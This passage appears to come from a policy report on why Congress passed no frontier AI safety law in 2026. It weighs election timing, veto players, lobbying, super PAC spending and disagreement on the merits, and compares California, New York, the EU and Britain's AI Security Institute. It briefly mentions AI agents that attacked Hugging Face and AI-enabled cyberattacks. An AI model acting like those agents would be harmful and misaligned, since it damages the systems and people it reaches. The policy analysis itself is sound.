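### Was it the calendar or the bill?

Several of the obstacles had little to do with the election.

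| Date in 2026 | Obstacle | Type |
|---|---|---|
| By late July | Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department's powers (Newsquawk) | Substance |
| 11 September | The House had one week left before the election and the Senate three (Reuters) | Calendar |
| 11 September | Senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold) | Substance |
| 15 September | Senator Barrasso cited a tight timeline and other priorities (Roll Call) | Calendar |
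| 15 September | Cruz did not know whether he could get bipartisan agreement (Roll Call) | Substance |
| 29 September | Without agreement, any markup had to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold) | Substance, which the calendar made worse |

Disagreement over the bill's substance seems to have been a bigger obstacle than election timing. In July, more than three months before the election, the senators had not agreed on how much power to give the Commerce Department, and they were still debating the government's powers in mid-September. If they had agreed in July, they could have used September to pass the bill through committee. The calendar did lengthen the delay. A week of haggling usually delays a bill by a week, but in late September it delayed this one by at least six weeks, into a session with little time.

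The election may also have affected the substance of the talks. Democrats who expected their party to gain seats could hold out for stricter rules, and Republicans could reasonably fear that any compromise would become the starting point for a tougher law in January. Either would look to a reporter like a disagreement over policy. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the September talks, and Klobuchar said during them that she was still working towards a bipartisan agreement. But the June report about Democrats who preferred to wait makes it plausible.

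### The midterm result and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The old Republican majorities stayed in place for a lame-duck session until early January.

The three senators' bill had not passed by early December, weeks after the election. This is only weak evidence that substance, rather than the calendar, was the main obstacle, because the election result had changed the negotiators' incentives. Democrats had little reason to accept a compromise in December when they would control both chambers in January. Lawmakers also had chip exports and the annual defence bill to deal with.

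A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of a Congress, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Committees also have to start over, in this case under Democratic chairs. A bill that loses a few weeks to a campaign can therefore lose many months of work.

Besides the SAFE AI Act, Crowell & Moring listed these proposals on frontier AI in mid-November:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
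|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require incident reports, audits and safety assessments, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June with support from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push for it |
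| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Not yet introduced |
| Cantwell's framework | Require prompt reports of incidents such as loss of control over AI agents | Policy outline |

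The proposals range from reporting duties to a ban, so members who agree that AI is dangerous could still spend months choosing between them. The Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws, an issue also raised in the September talks.

The election also weakened one of the few bipartisan agreements. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan might advance her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. A House majority can pass a bill without the minority's support. In the Senate, 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill, so a version that loses Republican support in the House could fail in the Senate.

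### The case that elections force action

Elections can also speed up action by making an issue matter to politicians' careers. John Hickenlooper described the period before the 2028 presidential election as a "two-year audition" in which Democrats must show they can deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety, according to WFTV. Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman promised that AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Cruz, who is about to lose his chairmanship, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. So many senators probably would not have said such things in one month without an election in which voters were angry about data centres.

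These are only promises so far, and Schumer has made similar ones before. As majority leader in 2023, he organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed to become law. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy also contributed, because the press and public couldn't follow the proposals or see why they were needed. A Democratic majority and an approaching presidential election were therefore not enough to produce an AI law in 2024.

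California's record is better evidence for the optimistic view. Its legislators faced the same November election as Congress, yet LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety laws in September. Under one, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. So a legislature can pass AI laws with an election approaching. The election may even have helped, because legislators had to finish their session by the end of August and could then campaign on what they had done.

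The laws are also what Nordhaus's reasoning would predict, because legislators could claim credit for AI safety before the election and companies would bear most of the costs later. The state has until January 2029, after both the 2026 and 2028 elections, to set up the auditor registry. Neither law includes the kill switch requirement from a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed.

### Divided government

From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will have to work with a Republican president. The historical record suggests this may cause less gridlock than many people expect. *Divided We Govern*, by the political scientist David Mayhew, identified 267 major laws from 1946 to 1990 and found that divided government was no less productive than one-party control. Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?* gives his averages as 13 major laws under one-party control and 12 under divided government. These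 must be figures per two-year Congress, since 267 laws over 22 Congresses comes to about 12 each.

Two of the most important environmental laws fit his finding, and both passed close to midterms. A Democratic Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990, less than three months before the election. In 1970 another Democratic Congress finished the Clean Air Act in a lame-duck session, and President Nixon signed it on the last day of the year. Both chambers had passed their own versions before the November vote and only had to reconcile them, whereas the AI safety bill of 2026 had not reached a committee vote.

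Other researchers have disputed Mayhew's conclusion. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of Congress, 1945-94* sorted all 17,663 public laws of those years by significance. It found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%, had no substantive effect on the number of important but non-landmark laws, and increased the number of trivial ones. Using data on significant acts from 1789 to 2010, Ansolabehere and Palmer found that one-party control was associated with about four more such acts per Congress in the twentieth century, but only one more in the nineteenth.

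Even if the critics are right, divided government would matter much less for some AI laws than for others. A duty to report incidents would probably count as important but not a landmark, and the evidence suggests that such laws pass about as often under divided government as under unified government. A licensing regime would be a landmark, so it would be less likely to pass under divided government, though still possible. These averages cover many presidents, however, and are a poor guide to what happens when a particular president has already said that he opposes new rules.

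### Do governments with longer horizons act sooner?

If elections are a major cause of delay, governments that don't face voters should have acted on AI earlier. Jacobs compared pension reforms in four countries that all hold elections, so that comparison can't test this. The European Commission offers a partial test because voters don't elect its members directly. Members serve five-year terms, and in most areas only the Commission can propose EU laws.

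The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's independence may explain why the EU started earlier than the US Congress. But the Commission's original draft paid little attention to general-purpose models, which matter most for loss of control. National governments and the directly elected European Parliament added rules for these models during the negotiations, so elected politicians deserve much of the credit for the part of the Act that deals with frontier AI. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, six months before elections to the Parliament, and the approaching vote probably gave them a reason to finish.

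The Commission differs from Congress in its role and goals, as well as in its exposure to voters. Proposing laws is one of its main jobs, and it wanted common rules so that companies could sell AI products across the EU. A body with the same powers might have moved just as early even if it faced regular elections.

China's national leaders face no competitive elections, and the country's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The rules mostly concern what content these services may generate for the public, and they require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. They show that a government without elections can regulate AI quickly when the technology threatens something it cares about, but they are poor evidence that it would act as quickly to keep AI systems under human control.

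## Vetoes, lobbying and real disagreement as rival explanations

In September 2026 AI risk probably had more political attention than ever, but Congress passed no law on it. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported late that month that the warnings seemed unlikely to get Congress or President Trump to act before the midterms. The only measure with a chance of passing was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

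The Senate's talks on a safety bill are awkward for the argument that lack of priority is the main obstacle, because the difficulties involved the bill's contents as well as the calendar. People who doubt the argument point to vetoes, lobbying and honest disagreement about what a law should do, any of which could stop a law even when it has everyone's attention.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that laws get harder to change as more people must agree and as their preferences differ more. A contested federal law in the United States usually needs a majority of the House, 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature.

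Suppose we rank possible AI laws by strictness from 0 to 10, and present law is at 1. Each veto player accepts any law that is closer to their ideal than present law is. (The numbers are invented.)

| Veto player | Ideal strictness | Strictest law they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| House majority | 7 | 10 (the top of the scale) |
| 60th senator | 4 | 7 |
| President | 1.5 | 2 |

Suppose that on a scale of how strict AI law is, current law is at 1, the House's ideal is 7 and the president's is 1.5. The president will veto anything further from his ideal than current law, so only a law between 1 and 2 can pass. If an accident frightens the House into raising its ideal to 9, that range stays the same. If the accident instead moves the president's ideal to 3, he will accept anything up to 5. On this view, attention helps only if it changes the mind of whichever veto holder wants change least.

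Overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Opponents of strict AI rules describe the obstacles similarly. Jesse Hunt, who speaks for a super PAC that wants light regulation, said after the midterms that AI rules "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the fact that Trump's veto will keep out what it calls heavy-handed regulation.

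A minority can also block a bill because it wants a stronger one. In the autumn, Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill meant to protect people from the energy costs of data centres, arguing that it didn't go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). Data centres angered voters more than any other AI issue, but that attention wasn't enough to get the bill passed.

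Trump's behaviour in September is the best test of whether attention changes a veto player's position. On 14 September he posted that the only "guardrails" AI needs are "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. Fifteen days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

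The accord has four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee then receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. But the government does not appoint a common auditor, and the accord does not set a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out the standards themselves.

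Trump moved from mockery to a signed document that includes outside auditors, but he stopped short of a law. Perhaps the pressure shifted his views a little, in which case more attention might move him further. Or perhaps he saw the accord as a substitute for a law, a way to relieve the pressure without giving anything up, in which case more attention would probably produce more accords.

Trump's objections seem to come from disagreement rather than lack of attention. The Associated Press reports that he sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship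 and education. A Democratic Congress could therefore pass an AI law that Trump would sign but that did not address loss of control.

### Lobbying works best when few people are watching

Lobbyists may use low public attention to their advantage. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made this case in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters took no interest. Legislators relied on the managers' expertise, and journalists had little reason to question it. Once voters cared, politicians had more to lose by siding with business, and lobbying had less influence.

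The limits on attention described earlier are unintended, as when alarm fades or a war displaces other issues. On Culpepper's account, opponents of a law have a reason to keep the subject quiet, so an issue's low rank in the polls could be partly their doing. This account also implies, as the veto account does not, that business should lose when an issue draws wide public attention.

A 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI is close to an experiment on this. Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, in a section that the fact-checking site PolitiFact put at about 450 words. The House passed the bill on 22 May on a party-line vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it, then wrote on 3 June: "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". In a post quoted in Fox News' *Marjorie Taylor Greene warns GOP members opposing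 DOGE cuts*, she said the section was on pages 278 and 279.

Hundreds of state leaders then objected. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes seven weeks in which the ban kept losing support. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save it by cutting it to five years and exempting some laws, including those on child protection and deepfakes. The revised version also tied states' federal broadband money to giving up their AI laws. Blackburn then changed sides and co-sponsored the amendment to remove the ban, which passed 99 to 1.

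The ban failed despite powerful support. It was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). It passed when few people had noticed it and failed when many had, as Culpepper would predict.

The 99-1 vote overstates the opposition to the ban, though. Cruz had championed the ban and voted to remove it only once he had clearly lost. The public pressure came mostly from state officials and campaigners rather than ordinary voters. Opponents also only had to delete a few paragraphs, which is much easier than writing a new law and getting a president to sign it. And the senators were defending something other than safety from rogue AI. Maria Cantwell, the amendment's other sponsor, spoke of state laws on robocalls,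 deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The supporters of a ban on state AI laws didn't give up either. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. By June 2026, less than a year after the ban failed, the White House and Senate Republicans were trying to trade limits on state AI laws for popular children's online safety bills, with Blackburn reportedly leading the Senate talks (Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*). This narrower version would have displaced only state laws on the same subjects as the federal package.

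### AI companies' money in the midterms

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

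Many of the ads said nothing about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and another that quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Groups with names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC paid for such ads. Leading the Future's first ad in Texas called its candidate a "Trump Conservative" and also did not mention AI, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

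This looks like quiet politics, since a donor can win a legislator's gratitude without starting a public argument. But Maloy was one of Public First's candidates, so the side with the popular position used the same method. A simpler explanation may be that the ad makers knew primary voters cared more about drug prices and Trump than about AI.

Leading the Future campaigned publicly against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, and was running for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him and ran an ad saying the law would eliminate jobs and empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats". Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost the primary in June. Money alone can't explain the result, since the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

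Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, told WIRED she thinks the aim was to scare other lawmakers away from AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If so, the effort partly backfired. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised safety advocates, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again.

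Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole election, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 won. Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects how many safe seats it picked.

Data for Progress and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. About 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterms, compared with 72% for the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received such funding. But Guardrails Action campaigns for AI regulation, and it's easy to tell a pollster that you disapprove of corporate money. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*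 (2026) had found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

The networks behaved as if their money had become a political liability. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept linked the retreat to public feeling about data centres and AI. Leading the Future, by contrast, favoured primaries because it considered spending there more effective for making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI policy (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

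*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes both networks as largely leaving the general election. Voters' objections to the industry's policy alone wouldn't explain why Public First left. Either voters disliked AI money from any source or primaries were a better use of the money, and the evidence doesn't show which.

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a lobby doesn't need many allies to stop a law. According to NDTV Profit, access to legislators is useful for blocking or diluting a bill, and a determined opponent has a much easier job than a sponsor. Quiet politics and veto players reinforce each other, because a bill that needs more people's consent gives a lobbyist more chances to find someone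 who will block it.

### Disagreement on the merits

Some of the people who blocked AI laws had studied the problem and accepted that the danger was real. The clearest example is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to write plans to prevent catastrophes, submit them to the attorney general, and be able to switch off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could also have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto.

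In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but objected to how the bill addressed it. He argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them.

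Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that Newsom's veto message faulted it both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Both criticisms can be true, since a rule can miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless uses. But the message also mentions that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and a governor with that in mind could find a good argument against almost any strict bill. One of the bill's co-sponsors called public support for it overwhelming (Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024)), but that support was not enough to make the veto politically damaging.

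Newsom's next actions help test his sincerity. He convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to work out better rules. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out the shutdown requirement.

This fits Newsom's claim that he objected to the remedy and not to regulation as such. But it fits one of his stated reasons badly, because SB 53 also picks out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The biggest change was in the burden on the companies, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before he signed it. The bill is consistent with the lobbying explanation, that the industry got a law it could accept, and with what Newsom would say, that he got a better law.

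New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Under the version the legislature passed in 2025, any AI company whose revenue exceeded $100 million had to make its security protocols public, report serious incidents, and ensure that its models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, but only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both states enacted their laws without AI being a top issue for voters, though only in a milder form.

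At the federal level, the most common argument on the merits is the race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson says that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead. He may be right about a moratorium, but the argument is weak against a duty to hire outside auditors, since the six companies in the accord have already agreed to work with them. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, took a middle position. He rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax but wanted the industry to design its own rules first. He thought Congress could then write some of them into law.

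Even lawmakers who want government testing disagree about which agency should do it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department. Lori Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, "out in the open" and away from the security agencies. Ted Lieu's kill switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

### The case against more executive power

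The choice of agency matters most to people who fear what a president would do with the power. The Cato Institute made this case in November 2026, after the midterms, arguing that a frontier safety bill has to deal with real risks without letting the government shut down the model of a company it dislikes. The same model that helps with a cyberattack can help with research or a political campaign, so a power to switch it off is also a power over speech.

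Cato proposes several limits on that power:

1. The law should define catastrophic risk as objectively as possible. Cato cites a draft by Anthropic that sets the line at contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The law should name the agency responsible for acting.
3. A judge should have to approve any shutdown, with a faster procedure for emergencies.
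4. The government should have to prove its case, and the developer should not have to prove a negative.

Cato also suggests changing liability law. A company is usually liable for harm its employees do on the job, but Cato says that current law doesn't treat AI agents the same way. Developers may therefore not have to pay for damage by internal agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Liability would give them a reason to contain their agents without officials deciding which models may run.

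Some evidence supports the worry about arbitrary power. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

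But the administration did this without a frontier AI law. If Congress passes nothing, presidents keep whatever powers they used in June, with no threshold written for AI and no need for a judge's prior approval. Cato more or less concedes this by calling for a narrow statute with checks, though it also wants that statute to override state laws on AI development. It also admits that strict protections would slow an emergency response. In a fast-spreading cyberattack, even an expedited hearing might come too late. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and members of Congress disagree about that.

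### What each explanation predicts

The attention levels below are rough judgements, since nobody polled the public regularly about these bills.

| Case | Attention | Who stood in the way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | High among companies and the press, low among voters | Newsom | Vetoed |
| Ban on state AI laws, House, May 2025 | Low | Nobody in the majority | Passed |
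| Ban on state AI laws, Senate, July 2025 | High among state officials and campaigners | 99 senators | Removed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Lower than for SB 1047 | Nobody with a veto | Signed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Low among voters | Hochul, until legislators agreed to changes | Signed in a milder form |
| White House accord, September 2026 | High | Trump, who opposed binding rules | Voluntary commitments |

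Each explanation makes a different prediction about quiet and loud periods, and some of the cases count against it.

| Explanation | Low attention | High attention |
|---|---|---|
| Priority is missing | Costly laws fail. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed, but both were modest | Costly laws pass. The accord and SB 1047 count against this |
| Veto players | Only what every veto player accepts can pass, as with SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The same, unless a veto player changes position. SB 1047 and the accord fit |
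| Quiet politics | Companies get what they want, as in the House vote on the ban | Companies lose, as in the Senate vote. The accord fits badly, since they escaped binding rules |
| Real disagreement | Narrow rules pass where informed people agree, as with SB 53 | Rival proposals multiply and strict ones fail, as with SB 1047 |

The veto account fits best, but partly because someone always withholds consent when a law fails, so we can always find a veto player afterwards. The account is informative only if we know the blocker's position beforehand. We knew Trump's in September 2026, but Newsom's was much less clear in 2024.

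The missing-priority account is weakest on cases that drew a lot of attention, such as SB 1047. Its defenders can reply that the bill never drew enough attention from voters, since a governor who expected to lose votes over a veto might have signed it. They can also say that a few weeks of alarm in September fall far short of the many months of attention a costly law needs. Both replies are fair, but they make the account harder to refute, because any failure can then be blamed on too little attention.

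The explanations are hardest to separate when an opponent who can block a bill stays in office longer than the public stays interested. Trump's term runs until January 2029, while news coverage of a typical shock fades in weeks. Suppose another AI attack happens in March 2027, the House passes a strict bill in May, and the Senate drops it in August because the president would veto it. It would be accurate to say that the alarm faded before the Senate could act, and also that the bill had no chance from the start. An opponent with a veto only has to wait, and waiting works better the faster attention fades.

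Political spending can also continue after public attention fades. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, whether or not voters are still thinking about AI. Lobbyists can fund studies and ads that make a remedy look doubtful, so an observer can't always tell whether a sincere-sounding objection started with them.

Phil Aroneanu, whose campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that once the position of those who want no limits breaks, it will "break dramatically". If he is right, attention could seem useless for years and then matter a great deal, and the accord would be an early sign of that break. The failures so far don't rule this out.

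The new Congress could produce better evidence in 2027 by sending Trump a modest bill on incident reports and audits while attention is still high. If he signs it, lack of priority was probably a large part of the problem. If he vetoes it and too few Republicans vote to override, vetoes were the main obstacle. If Democrats can't agree on a bill, disagreement over the remedy would be the better explanation, at least for that year.

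## What remains after attention moves on

An opponent who can block a law only has to wait for attention to fade, unless that attention has created something that works without it. Anthony Downs wrote, in the extract in *Issue-attention cycle*, that new institutions "almost always persist", but Congress replaced his own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, with the Community Services Administration soon afterwards, in 1975. It abolished that agency in 1981 and gave the states block grants instead. However, Head Start, a preschool programme that the office launched in 1965, still runs.

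### Fifty years of changes to federal agencies

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's remark on a much larger scale. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* they used the official manual of the US government to list every change in the structure of federal organisations from March 1933 to July 1982. They found 2,071 changes of three types:

- Initiation: the government sets up a new organisation.
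- Succession: it replaces an organisation with one or more new ones that deal with similar problems or people.
- Termination: it abolishes an organisation without replacing it.

Peters and Hogwood call it maintenance when an organisation carries on with the same task. Their count leaves this out, because an agency that does the same work for forty years produces no changes to record.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1930s were the busiest for agriculture and commerce, the 1940s for defence and the 1960s for welfare, while no area peaked in the 1950s. Environmental organisations had the most concentrated activity, with 67% of their changes in the 1970s, and natural resources had the least concentrated, with 29% in the peak decade.

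Peters and Hogwood also tested whether activity falls back to its old level after the peak. They could do this only for the five areas that peaked in the middle of the period: defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport. On average, activity in these areas was 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that the cycle is asymmetric, as Downs had expected.

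The 66% is hard to reproduce. In the paper's counts, education peaked in the 1970s, so there is no later decade to compare it with. The paper also leaves out housing, although it peaked in the 1940s. The decades differ in length too, since the "1930s" cover less than seven years and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. Dividing the counts by the number of years in each decade gives a more mixed result.

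| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak | Changes a year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Government activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The Cold War probably explains much of the rise in defence, so the evidence that a burst of attention permanently raises activity is fairly weak.

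The link with public opinion is stronger. Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in organisational activity with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked what the country's most important problem was. In seven of the twelve areas the polls covered, public salience and organisational activity peaked in the same decade. In another four, activity peaked a decade later, and in welfare it peaked before salience did. If the peaks had fallen at random across five decades, only two or three of the twelve pairs would have matched.

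But grouping events by decade can hide which came first and exaggerate short gaps. If government reorganised an area in 1971 and the public became worried about it in 1979, both peaks fall in the 1970s, although government moved first. If the worry came in 1969 and the reorganisation in 1970, they count as a decade apart. Peters and Hogwood call the findings tentative for this reason. They also warn that government can change an organisation without changing its policy, or the reverse. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, greatly changed its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure.

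Their most useful finding for AI is about what happens to new agencies. Among commerce organisations, successions, in which one organisation replaces another, made up 38% of changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s. One reason they give is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot quickly, and later have to design something better. Replacing an agency is also politically easier than creating one, because nobody has to argue again that the problem is the government's business, and the existing agency has staff and clients who will defend it.

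### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute was the world's first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, after the alarm of 2023 had faded. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, presented the new name as a clarification, telling the chair of the Commons science committee that it "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks, in which he included fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

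The institute's budget changed little. DSIT, the science department, planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a slow cut after inflation. Then, in October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that money covers the same four years, it raises the budget by half.

The funding increase followed renewed alarm about AI. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to the year's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The institute didn't keep AI risk high on the agenda by itself between 2023 and 2026, but when attention returned, ministers could fund an organization that already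 existed.

The AI Security Institute also had the staff to act at once. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), its scientists were evaluating the latest models in October, and the institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also tests leading systems before release and has given more than £15 million in research grants. The institute began in the science department, but the government now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister.

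In late November the institute helped to change the prime minister's priorities. When Andy Burnham took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The institute then wrote to him about the growing risks. Burnham told MPs that the institute thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain of this (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and asked the institute to publish its letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

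This is the best example in the history of AI policy of a body created during one wave of attention helping to start another. But an AI-enabled cyberattack had crippled the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and a prime minister might have turned to AI after that even without a letter. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted by The Week, thinks both the attack and the letter were needed.

The institute still cannot compel anyone. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee found the institute depends on voluntary cooperation and on being able to hire good people. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers to pause risky training, block releases and suspend services. Industry seems comfortable with the present arrangement. techUK's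 *Budget Bytes* calls the extra £120 million a "welcome win", since techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in its Budget submission. Developers may well value good government testing, but a tester without powers also places little burden on them.

### The American centre

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in the same month as Britain. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of opposing foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

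ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a very weak organisation. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

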